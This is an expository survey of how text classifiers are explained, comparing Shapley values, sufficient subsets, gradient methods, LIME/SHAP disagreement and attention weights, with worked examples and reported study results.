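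Lundberg and Lee offer evidence on the other side, from a study in which participants divided a profit among three men. The profit equaled the highest of the men's scores on a set of questions, which were 5, 4 and 0. The most common division among the 52 participants was $3, $2 and $0, which are the Shapley values. The four-line classifier has the same structure, because it returns the highest score available. However, the participants were deciding how much credit each man deserved, and Shapley values are designed for fair division. They might have answered differently if asked whose score determined the profit.

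### When several subsets are enough

Camburu and colleagues also wrote classifiers for beer reviews. These attach each opinion word to the nearest aspect word ("taste," "smell" or "appearance," or a variant such as "Tastes"). If several opinions of the same sign attach to one aspect, only the strongest counts. "Good" and "refreshing" are both worth 0.6, so the classifier for taste gives "Tastes good, refreshing" a score of 0.6. This prediction has two minimal sufficient subsets, {"Tastes", "good"} and {"Tastes", "refreshing"}.

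*Unifying Formal Explanations* also covers contrastive reasons, which are sets of features that one could change to alter the prediction. One can change this score by deleting either "Tastes" or both opinion words, so it has two contrastive reasons as well.

Many explainers report only one sufficient subset. An exception is the sufficient input subsets procedure, which Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, designed to find several. It needs a threshold that the score must reach, and works like this:

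1. Mask each remaining word in turn to see which one the score can best do without, and remove that word. Repeat until no words remain, keeping track of the order.
2. Put the words back in reverse order, starting with the last one removed, until the score reaches the threshold. These words are a sufficient input subset.
3. Set that subset aside and repeat both steps on the rest of the text. Stop when the remaining words, taken together, no longer reach the threshold.

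For the input "Tastes good, refreshing" and a threshold of 0.6, masking "Tastes" would reduce the score to 0, while masking either opinion word would leave it at 0.6. If the procedure breaks the tie by removing "good," it then removes the other two words, puts them back, and reports {"Tastes", "refreshing"}. That leaves only "good," which scores 0 without an aspect word, so the procedure stops. It misses {"Tastes", "good"} because it has already set "Tastes" aside.

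Carter and colleagues require the subsets to be disjoint to keep the search fast and the list short. They also prove that masking all the reported subsets together changes the decision, but the list can still omit valid subsets. "Good" can't reach the threshold alone, as the theorem implies, yet it belongs to a valid subset that the procedure never reports.

They applied the procedure to a neural network that predicts aroma ratings from beer reviews. One review of a barley wine contained three disjoint subsets that each sufficed for a high rating, but most reviews yielded only one or two. These counts are a minimum, since they leave out overlapping subsets. The subsets were short, with a median length of 3.9 percent of the text. The sentences that human annotators had marked as describing the aroma often did not suffice. In one review, the network's rating fell from 0.93 to about 0.62 when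 only the annotator's sentences remained.

A complete list isn't always a good explanation either. Suppose a classifier calls a review positive if it contains at least three of ten favorable words, and a review contains all ten. Any three of those words form a minimal sufficient subset, so there are 120 such subsets. The disjoint procedure would report three of them, which isn't enough to infer the simple rule.

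*Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) proposes shortening the list by merging the subsets into a score for each word. The paper uses the stricter kind of sufficiency, under which the prediction must hold whatever values the other features take, but its formulas apply to any collection of subsets. One formula counts the subsets that contain a word, so "Tastes" gets 2 and the opinion words get 1 each. Another gives each word $1/|S|$ for every subset $S$ that contains it, so "Tastes" gets 1 and the others get 0.5. The "responsibility index" uses only the smallest subset containing the word, so all three get 0.5. Whether "Tastes" is twice as important as "good" or equally important therefore depends on the formula.

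Biradar and colleagues prove that each formula is the only one with a certain set of desirable properties. They also prove that no formula can have all four of these properties: a word in no subset gets zero, a word's position makes no difference, a word never loses credit by appearing in additional subsets, and the scores always add up to 1. So even the merged score depends on which properties someone chose to give up.

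### Where each type misleads

Shapley values can't show whether a word is redundant. Imagine a classifier that adds 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good." For the first sentence, it gives the same score and the same Shapley values as the four-line classifier, but it needs both words to reach 0.7. Minimal sufficient subsets do distinguish the two classifiers, since the adding classifier's only such subset is {"nice", "good"}.

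When opinions cancel out, the minimal sufficient subset leaves out too much. Another of the beer classifiers adds up the scores for all three aspects and caps the total at 1. Given "The beer has an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste," it computes 1 + 0.6 − 0.6 = 1. Camburu and colleagues give {"amazing", "appearance"} as the minimal sufficient subset. This omits the smell and the taste, although the classifier used both.

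Shapley values do better here, but they are still not a good explanation. Calculating them from the classifier's rules gives 0.63 for "amazing", 0.33 for "good" and −0.30 for "bad", so the opposing opinions are visible. (The paper prints somewhat different values, which support the same point.) But the values don't show that "good smell" and "bad taste" cancel exactly. "Appearance" and "smell" also get 0.15 each while "taste" gets only 0.03, which suggests that taste counts for less, although the classifier treats all three aspects alike.

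Deleting words to find out what they contribute causes another problem, because the explainer has to run the classifier on texts that nobody wrote, and the classifier may process those texts differently. For example, the smell classifier gives "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell" a score of −0.3 because of "peculiar." Deleting "Tastes" makes "horrible" attach to "smell," and the score falls to −1. The Shapley values include this effect, so "Tastes" gets +0.26, "horrible" −0.14 and "peculiar" only −0.13.

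If the review says "amazing" instead of "horrible," the classifier still returns −0.3 for the same reason. But the Shapley value of "Tastes," calculated from the classifier's rules, changes to −0.33 (the paper's printed values differ here too). The minimal sufficient subset is {"peculiar", "smell"} for both reviews, as one would want.

Deletion can also create false sufficient subsets. In "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing," the classifier for taste uses the first "amazing." But "Tastes" and the second "amazing" also suffice together, because once "smell" is deleted, the second "amazing" attaches to "Tastes." The Shapley values are more informative here, with 0.42 for the first "amazing" and 0.08 for the second.

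Trained language models have similar problems. *TabSHAP* (2026) gives the example of masking the "5" in "Age: 50," which can leave the model with "Age: 0." This replaces the person's age with a false one rather than withholding it.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) describe a subtler case in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Suppose someone trains a network to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary, and an explainer then replaces each word with a mask token. The network never saw this token while learning the task, so its response to it depends largely on the network's settings and random starting values. Every explanation compares the network's response to the real word with this arbitrary response.

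Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words by removing some at random and measuring how accurate the networks remained. Using a mask token, or stopping the network from attending to the words, reduced accuracy the least. On short film-review sentences, replacing words with zeros lowered one network's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than the mask token did. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) had proposed averaging over possible substitute words to avoid unnatural text, but in this comparison accuracy with that approach was regularly more than 10 points below the best. This doesn't prove that averaging gives worse explanations, since the substitute words may add sentiment of their own.

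Hase and colleagues propose also training the network on texts with most of their words removed. This improved accuracy on such texts by up to 22.9 points and lowered it on ordinary texts by an average of 0.7 points. But it produces a different network, so it can't repair the explanations of one already in use.

The method of removing words can even reverse the result of testing an explanation. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested whether a rationale preserves a model's prediction better than random words do, either by deleting the rest of the text or by filling the gaps with words from other texts. For one language model judging whether one sentence follows from another, the rationales beat random words 86 percent of the time with deletion and 43 percent with filling. In 5 of 28 combinations of model and dataset, whether the rationales passed the threshold for positive evidence depended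 on the method. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both results and treating the gap between them as a measure of uncertainty.

### What a clear question settles

Camburu and colleagues argue that Shapley values and minimal sufficient subsets can be more informative together than separately. This is easy to verify for the first sentence. The subset {"nice"} shows that "nice" alone scores 0.7, so adding "good" to it changes nothing. The Shapley value of "good", 0.3, must then be half of what "good" scores alone, which gives 0.6. Together, the two explanations reveal how the classifier treats every combination of these words. This doesn't work for the "very good" sentence, where three words matter and there are too many combinations to recover. If both explanations rely on deletion, both can also contain artefacts.

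They leave the choice between the two types of explanation to users, and ask researchers to state which type an explainer is meant to produce. Otherwise a benchmark designed for one type may penalize an explainer that correctly produces the other. They did not test whether people benefit from seeing both.

They defend such simple classifiers by arguing that neural networks sometimes rely on simple word combinations too. This shows that the problem exists, but not how often it affects real networks.

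Both explanations are correct about how the score depends on the words, but neither can show which program produced it. For the first sentence, the four-line program stops when it finds "nice" and never checks for a plain "good." Another program could look for all three phrases and return the highest score. It would give the same output for every possible text, so its Shapley values and minimal sufficient subsets would always be the same too, even though it does check for "good."

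Making the question precise eliminates many of the alternative explanations. Once the units, the method of removing words and the output to explain are specified, the four-line classifier has exactly one set of Shapley values for each sentence. Researchers have measured disagreement between explainers on trained models many times, but it doesn't prove that any explainer is unfaithful, because the explanations may be answers to different questions.

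"Tastes good, refreshing" is different because it has two minimal sufficient subsets, "Tastes" with "good" and "Tastes" with "refreshing", no matter how carefully one asks which words suffice. Asking for the shortest subset doesn't help, since both contain two words. The classifier unambiguously requires "Tastes" and either opinion word, although *ReasonX* (2026) describes such cases as ambiguity in the explanation. An explanation that names only one of the opinion words is therefore true but incomplete.

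## Explanation methods that disagree about the same classifier

Nobody can check an explanation of a trained neural network against a set of written rules, as anyone can with the four-line classifier. Someone who runs several explainers on one prediction may get different heat-maps and have to decide how to interpret them. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how often explainers disagree and how people deal with it.

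In interviews with 25 data scientists who regularly explain models at US technology and financial companies, 22 said they almost always used several explainers on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the explainers disagree. One had seen "bankruptcy" count toward a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another, and would have trusted the prediction only with the first explanation. All but one thought that the raw scores of different explainers can't be compared directly. They instead compared the top features, their order and their signs.

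Krishna and colleagues compared six explainers on eight models and four datasets. The datasets contain records about criminal defendants, records about loan applicants, news text, and images. Four of the explainers use gradients, which measure how quickly the model's score changes when the input changes slightly. For text, the input is the list of numbers that represents each token inside the network.

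- Vanilla Gradient uses this rate of change as the token's importance.
- SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the input, each with some random noise.
- Gradient × Input multiplies the gradient by the numbers that represent the token.
- Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline, such as all zeros, to the real input, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two.
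- LIME deletes random sets of words, fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores, and uses that model's coefficients.
- KernelSHAP does the same, but weights the shortened texts so that the coefficients estimate Shapley values.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose that two explainers, P and Q, give these invented scores to the words of "The film is not bad":

| | The | film | is | not | bad |
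|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Q | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.30 | −0.50 |

Krishna and colleagues define feature agreement as the share of the top $k$ words that two explanations have in common, ranking words by the size of their scores and ignoring the signs. For $k = 2$, both explanations pick "not" and "bad," so

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|\text{top}_2(P) \cap \text{top}_2(Q)|}{2} = \frac{2}{2} = 1.$$

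Sign agreement counts only the shared words that have the same sign in both explanations. Only "not" does, so sign agreement is 1/2. Rank agreement counts only the shared words in the same position. P puts "not" first and Q puts "bad" first, so rank agreement is 0.

Rank correlation (Spearman's) uses all the words. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of word $i$, and $n$ is the number of words, then

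$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{5 \times 24} = 0.8,$$

because "film" is third in both explanations and each of the other words moves by one place. These two explanations therefore agree perfectly, fairly well, by half or not at all, depending on the measure.

Krishna and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network, which processes a text word by word, to sort news sentences into four topics, with 90.7 percent accuracy. They explained its predictions for 7,600 test sentences and set $k$ to 11, a quarter of the average sentence length. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of explainers. Feature agreement was higher between some gradient methods, reaching 0.61 for Vanilla Gradient and Gradient × Input. LIME's rank correlations with the other explainers were about 0.4 to 0.6, and KernelSHAP's were about 0.2 to 0.4.

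Unlike the alpha that Sullivan and colleagues used for human readers, these measures of the top words don't correct for chance. If two explainers ranked the words of a 44-word sentence at random, their feature agreement would average 0.25 and their rank agreement about 0.02. A feature agreement of 0.61 is therefore well above chance but far from consensus. A rank agreement below 0.1 may exaggerate the disagreement, since moving a single word from first place to eleventh shifts all the other top words and reduces rank agreement to 0.

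Chance overlap between explanations also makes the datasets hard to compare. Krishna and colleagues found more disagreement on text than on tabular data and suggest that disagreement may grow with the number of features. But the defendant records have only seven features, and the main comparison used the top five. Any two sets of five out of seven share at least three, so feature agreement could not fall below 0.6.

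### How people choose between explanations

In a separate study, 25 researchers and practitioners looked at pairs of explanations of a neural network trained on the defendant data. They saw at least some disagreement in 96 percent of cases. When choosing which explanation they would rely on, they picked KernelSHAP 66.7 percent of the time and Gradient × Input 7.0 percent.

Their reasons fell into three main groups. In 33 percent of cases, they thought one method was better in general, for example because its theory was more rigorous or its paper more recent. In 32 percent, one explanation matched their intuition better. In 23 percent, they said LIME and SHAP (the family of methods that includes KernelSHAP) suit tabular data.

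Someone who chooses between explanations by intuition will pick the one that seems most plausible. For the imagined classifier that relies on "score," they would favor a heat-map that highlights "superb." This approach fails when an explanation would have been most useful, because it discards the evidence that the model does something unexpected.

Fourteen participants had encountered disagreements between explanation methods in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving them, and two suggested measuring how faithful each explanation is. The often-quoted figure that 86 percent of practitioners use arbitrary rules or don't know what to do is based on these 14 people.

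### Text classifiers and the choice of correlation

*Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) compared explainers on two kinds of text classifier, a recurrent network (a BiLSTM) and a small transformer (DistilBERT). Besides LIME and Integrated Gradients, it tested DeepLIFT, which compares the network's internal activity on the input with that on a reference input and passes the differences back to the tokens. It also tested Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which build on Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT respectively to approximate Shapley values.

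They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the number of token pairs that two explanations rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings score 1, and unrelated rankings average 0.

Average tau was 0.43 for the recurrent network and 0.11 for the transformer. On SST-2, the collection of short film-review sentences, the two classifiers were about equally accurate (83 and 84 percent), but tau between Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT was 0.87 for the recurrent network and 0.05 for the transformer. So two explainers can seem interchangeable on one classifier and almost unrelated on another. Even Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which many users would both call "SHAP," had an average tau of only 0.28.

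Part of this disagreement may be about words that nobody cares about. Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, illustrate this with the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." One imaginary explainer gives the first six words scores rising from 0.01 to 0.06, and another gives them scores falling from 0.06 to 0.01. Both give "great" a far higher score (1.00 and 0.80). The 15 pairs among the first six words are all in opposite orders, and the six pairs that include "great" are in the same order, so

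$$\tau = \frac{6 - 15}{21} \approx -0.43.$$

Anyone looking at the two heat-maps would say that they agree. Pearson's correlation, which compares the scores themselves and not their ranks, is 0.99.

Jukić and colleagues recommend Pearson's correlation for this reason, and it was consistently higher than tau in their experiments. With DistilBERT, average agreement was 0.28 instead of 0.15 on SST-2, and 0.36 instead of 0.18 on IMDb reviews. Switching to Pearson's correlation therefore removes some of the disagreement but leaves most of it. Higher values also don't make it a better measure. In the *Rashomon* example, it depends entirely on "great" and would be −1 without that word. It can also be much lower than a rank correlation. For "The film is not bad," it is about 0.03 because P and Q give "bad" opposite signs, which didn't affect Spearman's correlation.

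### Do ambiguous texts cause more disagreement?

Jukić and colleagues found that explainers agreed more on ambiguous texts than on clear ones, although one would expect the reverse. They sorted texts by how the model's predictions changed over five rounds of training. A text was easy if the model classified it correctly after every round, hard if it never did, and ambiguous if it did so after only two or three. On SST-2, the average Pearson correlation between explainers was 0.24 for easy texts, 0.30 for hard ones and 0.36 for ambiguous ones. Ambiguous texts also had the highest agreement in the other three datasets.

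They suggest that easy texts contain many cues for the same label. Small changes to such a text hardly affect the prediction, so gradient-based explainers have little signal to use. When a text is ambiguous, the model is close to switching labels, and small changes have large effects that the explainers can detect. As expected, the gradients inside the network tended to be smaller for texts that it classified confidently.

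This can't be the whole explanation, though. When Jukić and colleagues trained the model differently, the relationship between confidence and gradient size vanished, but the explanation methods still agreed more on ambiguous texts than on easy ones in all four datasets. They also didn't count the cues in each text, so the idea that redundant cues cause disagreement remains a hypothesis.

"Ambiguous" here also means that a model's predictions waver during training, which is different from label variation. They could waver because readers disagree about the text or because it is sarcastic, oddly worded or mislabeled. Still, the result fits the invented film review well. "The plot drags, but the acting is superb" could make a model's predictions waver, but explainers would have two obvious words to find. The longer version, with its gorgeous score and the wish to watch the film again, has a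 clearer label and more ways to explain it. Testing whether explainers also disagree about texts that people disagree about would require comparing explainers on texts with several human labels each.

### Should different methods agree at all?

Jukić and colleagues assume that a trained model has only one correct ranking of features for each decision, so if two explainers disagree, at least one must be unfaithful. The four-line classifier is a counterexample. A more general objection is that explainers often compute different things.

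Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight explainers, including all six in the Krishna study, can be described as approximating the complicated model with a simple one near the input. If $f$ is the model, $x_0$ the input and $\mathcal{G}$ a class of simple models, such as linear ones, the explanation is

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi).$$

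Here $\xi$ is a random change to the input, $\mathcal{Z}$ determines which changes are likely, and $\ell$ measures how poorly $g$ approximates $f$ after such a change. The explainers differ only in $\mathcal{Z}$ and $\ell$. Vanilla Gradient uses vanishingly small changes, while SmoothGrad uses points scattered around the input. Integrated Gradients uses points on the line from zero to the input, and Gradient × Input uses only the input end of that line. LIME and KernelSHAP both use versions of the input with some features missing, but weight them differently.

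This explains a pattern that Krishna and colleagues found. On the defendant data, Vanilla Gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. In the framework of Han and colleagues, the two methods in each pair become identical as the region they use shrinks.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), gives an example with a single feature. Suppose the model's score is $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$, where $x$ could stand for the amount of praise in a review. The score rises steeply at first and then levels off. At $x = 1$, the gradient is $5e^{-5}$, or about 0.034, so Gradient × Input also gives 0.034. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives $f(1) - f(0)$, or about 0.993, almost 30 times as much. Both results are correct, but they measure different things. Gradient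 × Input is small because a little more praise would barely change the score, while Integrated Gradients is large because praise is responsible for nearly all of the score.

Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. A simple explanation can imitate the model well in one neighborhood, but there is always another neighborhood where its worst error is at least as large as the distance between the model and the class of simple models. So there is no point in looking for the best explainer without specifying a neighborhood. They instead propose a minimum requirement that an explainer should exactly recover any model that is itself simple enough. But several methods can meet this requirement and still disagree about a neural network.

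Sarpong and Commey identify five choices behind such explanations: what it means for a feature to be absent, which baseline to compare with, which path to follow from the baseline, which changes to the input to consider, and how to pass credit back through the network. They hold that disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share the first four choices. Before reporting a disagreement, one should check that both methods explain the same output in the same units, compare their baselines and definitions of absence, and measure the sampling error.

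The checks are sensible, but the principle seems too strong. For a linear model, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values all give the same scores if they use a baseline of zero. If the scores differ, the model can't be linear, and someone who knows how the methods work can sometimes learn more about the model from the difference. In the example above, they could tell from the gap between 0.034 and 0.993 that the score has leveled off.

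Different definitions don't account for every disagreement. The framework of Han and colleagues doesn't cover DeepLIFT, so it doesn't explain DeepLIFT's near-zero agreement with Integrated Gradients on DistilBERT. An explainer can also be biased toward particular words or positions. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tests six explainers for this bias, using artificial sequences of periods and commas to separate it from the meaning of a text. If an explainer favors the first word of every text regardless of what the classifier does, its disagreement with other methods reflects a fault in the explainer.

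### Running the same explainer twice

A single explanation method can also give different explanations for the same prediction, and differences in definition can't account for this. Exact Shapley values require the model's score for every subset of the features, and the number of subsets doubles with each additional feature, so SHAP uses samples. It fills in missing features with values from a set of background examples, and a different random set can produce a different explanation.

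Hwang and colleagues tested how much SHAP explanations depend on the choice of background examples, using tabular data about loans, income and diabetes. They kept the trained model and the input fixed and ran SHAP five times, each with a different set of 100 background examples, the number used in the official tutorials. For a transformer trained on a large credit dataset, the most important feature differed in 42.9 percent of the pairs of runs. A rejected applicant could therefore get different main reasons from two runs on the same model and application.

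Results were much more stable on the smaller German Credit and diabetes datasets, where the usual top feature came first in about 96 to 97 percent of runs. Here too, the apparent stability depended on the measure. The distance between the lists of scores was never alarming, but the top three features often changed, because a small change in scores can reorder features that are almost equally important.

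Explanations were generally less stable for uncertain predictions, which is closer to what most people would expect than Jukić and colleagues' findings on agreement between explainers. But some confident predictions also had very unstable explanations, and on the large credit dataset, several types of model had less stable explanations for confident predictions than for uncertain ones. So a confident prediction doesn't guarantee that different explainers will agree or that one explainer will give the same explanation each time.

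More computation can reduce sampling error, although one configuration on the large credit dataset already took about 24 hours on a powerful graphics processor. Summarizing the background data with a few representative clusters takes less computation and made the runs much more alike. But it also changed the definition of a missing feature, so a very stable explainer can still compute something other than what its user wanted. With a decision tree, the top three features differed substantially from those found using all the training data in 89 percent of comparisons for the clustered background, and in 6 percent for ordinary random samples.

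Sampling error is probably not the main cause of the disagreements Krishna and colleagues found, because they either increased the number of samples until the explanations hardly changed or used far more samples than recommended. For the defendant data, KernelSHAP used all 128 subsets of the seven features. The percentages from Hwang and colleagues don't transfer directly to text, but sampling is no easier there, because a review has far more subsets of words than a loan application has subsets of features.

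### Training a model so that explainers agree

Instead of choosing between explainers, one can try to build a model on which they agree. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, add agreement to the loss function, the quantity that training minimizes:

$$L = (1 - \lambda)\,\ell_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\bigl[\mu\, s(E_1, E_2) + (1 - \mu)\, p(E_1, E_2)\bigr].$$

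The first term penalizes wrong predictions. $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the explanations from two explainers, $s$ is their Spearman correlation and $p$ is their Pearson correlation. $\lambda$ sets the weight of agreement relative to accuracy, and $\mu$ sets the weight of ranks relative to scores. The paper prints a plus sign before the second $\lambda$, which would reward disagreement. The two explainers were Vanilla Gradient and Integrated Gradients, because training requires explainers with smooth formulas.

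On housing data, with $\lambda = 0.5$, the share of feature pairs that these two explainers put in the same order rose from 87 to 96 percent. It also rose from 56 to 79 percent for SmoothGrad and LIME, which played no part in training. The improvement carried over to new data, but the models became somewhat less accurate:

| Test accuracy (%) | Linear model | Network, λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 |
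|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 74.4 | 79.1 | 79.0 | 77.9 |
| California housing | 81.5 | 84.9 | 83.2 | 82.5 |
| Electricity | 73.3 | 81.3 | 80.1 | 79.0 |

Schwarzschild and colleagues consider the loss of accuracy acceptable as long as the network beats a linear model, which would be easier to explain anyway. On the housing data, however, setting $\lambda = 0.5$ removed about half of the network's advantage over the linear model. When they used only the Pearson term, accuracy fell to 80.3 percent, below the linear model's.

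They also tested whether the explainers agreed only because their explanations had become meaningless. They doubled the number of features by adding random ones, trained new models, and counted how often at least one random feature appeared among the top five. After training for agreement, this rate fell from 11.8 to 9.1 percent for LIME on the electricity data and from 43.1 to 0.1 percent for SmoothGrad on the bank data, but rose from 8.7 to 20.4 percent for SHAP on the housing data. All of these rates are far below the 98 percent or more expected by chance, so the explanations hadn't become meaningless. The test doesn't show whether the explainers ranked the real features correctly.

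The method made the trained networks more linear, but this alone does not account for the improved agreement. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, also made networks more linear but hardly improved agreement.

All of these experiments used tables with six or seven features. For text, Jukić and colleagues tried two penalties from earlier research that had improved explanations based on attention, a mechanism that weights tokens inside the network. In both of their classifiers, the internal representation of each token also contains information about its neighbors. Mixing of this kind could make it hard for an explainer to assign credit to individual words. The penalty called tying keeps each token's internal representation $h_i$ close to the numbers $e_i$ that represented it at the start:

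$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \lVert h_i - e_i \rVert_2^2,$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens. The other penalty, conicity, discourages the tokens in a text from all having similar representations.

For DistilBERT, tying raised the average Pearson correlation between explainers from 0.28 to 0.60 on SST-2 and from 0.36 to 0.51 on IMDb. F1 changed little, from 0.83 to 0.82 on SST-2 and from 0.86 to 0.88 on IMDb, partly because Jukić and colleagues chose the strongest penalty that kept F1 within three points of the original on validation data. Conicity was less reliable and left agreement on SST-2 unchanged.

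### Does more agreement mean more faithfulness?

Jukić and colleagues think disagreement and unfaithfulness have a common cause, because penalties designed to make attention more faithful also made other explainers agree. The hypothesis is reasonable, but they had no independent way to check which words the models used, and they acknowledge that their approach assumes most explainers are close to the truth.

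Explainers can also agree because they are similar, even if both are wrong. In the recurrent network, DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP had a correlation of 1.00 on all four datasets, since one builds on the other. Jukić and colleagues included this pair in their averages, while Neely and colleagues left such pairs out.

Likelihood ratios make this more precise. In the earlier example, one heat-map from explainer B had a ratio of 9. If a second explainer is equally good and its errors are independent of B's, two heat-maps that both highlight "superb" have a ratio of

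$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.1} = 81.$$

If the explainers always make the same errors, the ratio is still 9, and the second explanation adds no evidence. Training explainers to agree could make their explanations more accurate or make their errors more alike. Either way, agreement becomes weaker evidence, because the training would have produced it even if both explanations were wrong.

Neely and colleagues recommend that researchers stop judging explainers by agreement. A ranking captures only a small part of what a model does, so many rankings could be equally faithful. Also, if agreement were the standard, their results would imply that at most one of the explainers is close to ideal for DistilBERT, but wouldn't show which one.

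Sarpong and Commey describe a better test, in which researchers add artificial cue words to the training data, verify that the classifier relies on them, and check whether each explainer ranks them near the top. Running this test before and after training for agreement between explainers would show whether faithfulness also improved. Its weakness, as Jukić and colleagues point out, is that it reveals the true importance of only the planted words.

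Even a successful test would apply only to the new model. If a company already uses a classifier whose explanations conflict, training a new one doesn't show why the old one made its decisions.

### Choosing the convenient explanation

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish situations by the interests of the people involved. A developer debugging a model wants to find its faults, while a bank that has to explain a rejected loan application has a reason to prefer an explanation that nobody can challenge. The bank often controls the model, the explainer and the settings, so it can try several combinations and present the most convenient result. This selection is hard to detect because each explanation may be a correct output of a respected method.

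Someone who wants an explanation that plays down a suspicious feature may only need to rerun one explainer. Suppose the applicant's postcode comes first in 70 percent of SHAP runs. In five independent runs, the chance that something else comes first at least once is $1 - 0.7^5$, or about 83 percent. An employer who uses a text classifier to reject cover letters could do the same, and a letter contains many more harmless words to point to.

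The provider can also manipulate the model itself. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack in which someone trains a model to discriminate on real applications but not on the artificial inputs that LIME and KernelSHAP generate. The explainers then produce harmless-looking explanations for discriminatory decisions.

An auditor could require the provider to name the explainer, baseline, number of samples and random seed in advance. This prevents selection after the fact, but the provider may already know which settings produce flattering explanations. Fixing the settings also doesn't make the explanations informative. The central result of *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) is that common explanations of single predictions are uninformative about a model unless one can assume that the model is simple or robust enough. The provider may have good grounds for that assumption,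 but an auditor who can't examine the model would have to trust the provider.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that auditors would often do better to test the decisions directly than to ask for explanations. To find out whether a classifier penalizes women's cover letters, for example, auditors could submit pairs of letters that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the results. Where society is unwilling to leave the provider any discretion, Bordt and colleagues would forbid black-box models and require ones that people can understand directly.

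The participants who chose the explanation that matched their intuition were acting in good faith, but they too could end up with whichever explanation made the model look most sensible.

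## Rival explanations read from inside the network: attention weights and circuits

An analyst who runs LIME, SHAP and a gradient method on a trained classifier has to decide which explanation to believe. For several years, attention seemed to make that decision unnecessary, because a network with an attention layer calculates a weight for every token as part of each prediction. Many researchers displayed these weights as heatmaps and treated them as explanations for the network's predictions.

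Most of the classifiers in the dispute that followed were recurrent networks with a single attention layer. Such a network reads the text in both directions and builds a hidden state for each token, a list of numbers that describes the token in its context. The attention layer gives each hidden state a weight. No weight is negative, and together they add up to 1. If $h_t$ is the hidden state of token $t$ and $\alpha_t$ is its weight, the network computes the weighted average

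$$h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$$

and predicts the label from this average alone. A token with a weight of 0.8 supplies most of what the final layer receives, so it is natural to call it important. But the inventors of attention wanted better accuracy, and Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, point out that they never claimed people could interpret the weights.

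A weight also belongs to a hidden state, not to a word. In "The plot drags, but the acting is superb," the hidden state of "acting" can contain information about "superb," because the network has read both. Suppose the final layer would give the hidden states of "drags," "acting" and "superb" scores of −2, 3 and 3 (invented numbers), and the other tokens have no weight. With weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the total is

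$$0.1 \times (-2) + 0.1 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 3 = 2.5.$$

With weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, it is also 2.5. One heat-map highlights "superb," the other highlights "acting," and the prediction is identical.

### Very different weights, the same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, looked for such cases in trained classifiers. They began by checking whether attention agrees with two other measures of importance, the gradient and the leave-one-out score. These are the average values of Kendall's tau for the two film-review datasets, with ranges where positive and negative predictions differed:

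| | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and gradient, recurrent network | 0.38–0.40 | 0.37 |
| Attention and leave-one-out, recurrent network | 0.33–0.34 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Attention and gradient, network without context | 0.69 | 0.65–0.66 |

The network in the last row processes each word separately before averaging, so its hidden states contain nothing about neighboring words. Attention agrees much better with the other measures in this network, which suggests that the recurrent network's mixing of words causes the disagreement. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that unimportant words add noise to Kendall's tau, but reply that the gradient and leave-one-out scores generally agreed with each other much better, although the same noise should have affected them. As with any two explainers, low agreement still can't show which measure is unfaithful.

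Their better-known experiment changed the attention weights of a trained network, kept its hidden states fixed, and recorded what happened to the prediction. It needs one measure for changes in the prediction and another for changes in the weights. For predictions $\hat{y}_1$ and $\hat{y}_2$, which give each label a probability, the total variation distance is

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_1, \hat{y}_2) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |\hat{y}_{1i} - \hat{y}_{2i}|.$$

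With only two labels, this is simply the change in the probability of "positive." For two sets of weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ with average $\bar{\alpha}$, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha_1, \alpha_2) = \frac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_1 \,\|\, \bar{\alpha}) + \frac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_2 \,\|\, \bar{\alpha}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p_t \ln \frac{p_t}{q_t}.$$

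It is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights that share no tokens. The two heat-maps for "superb" and "acting" are 0.31 apart.

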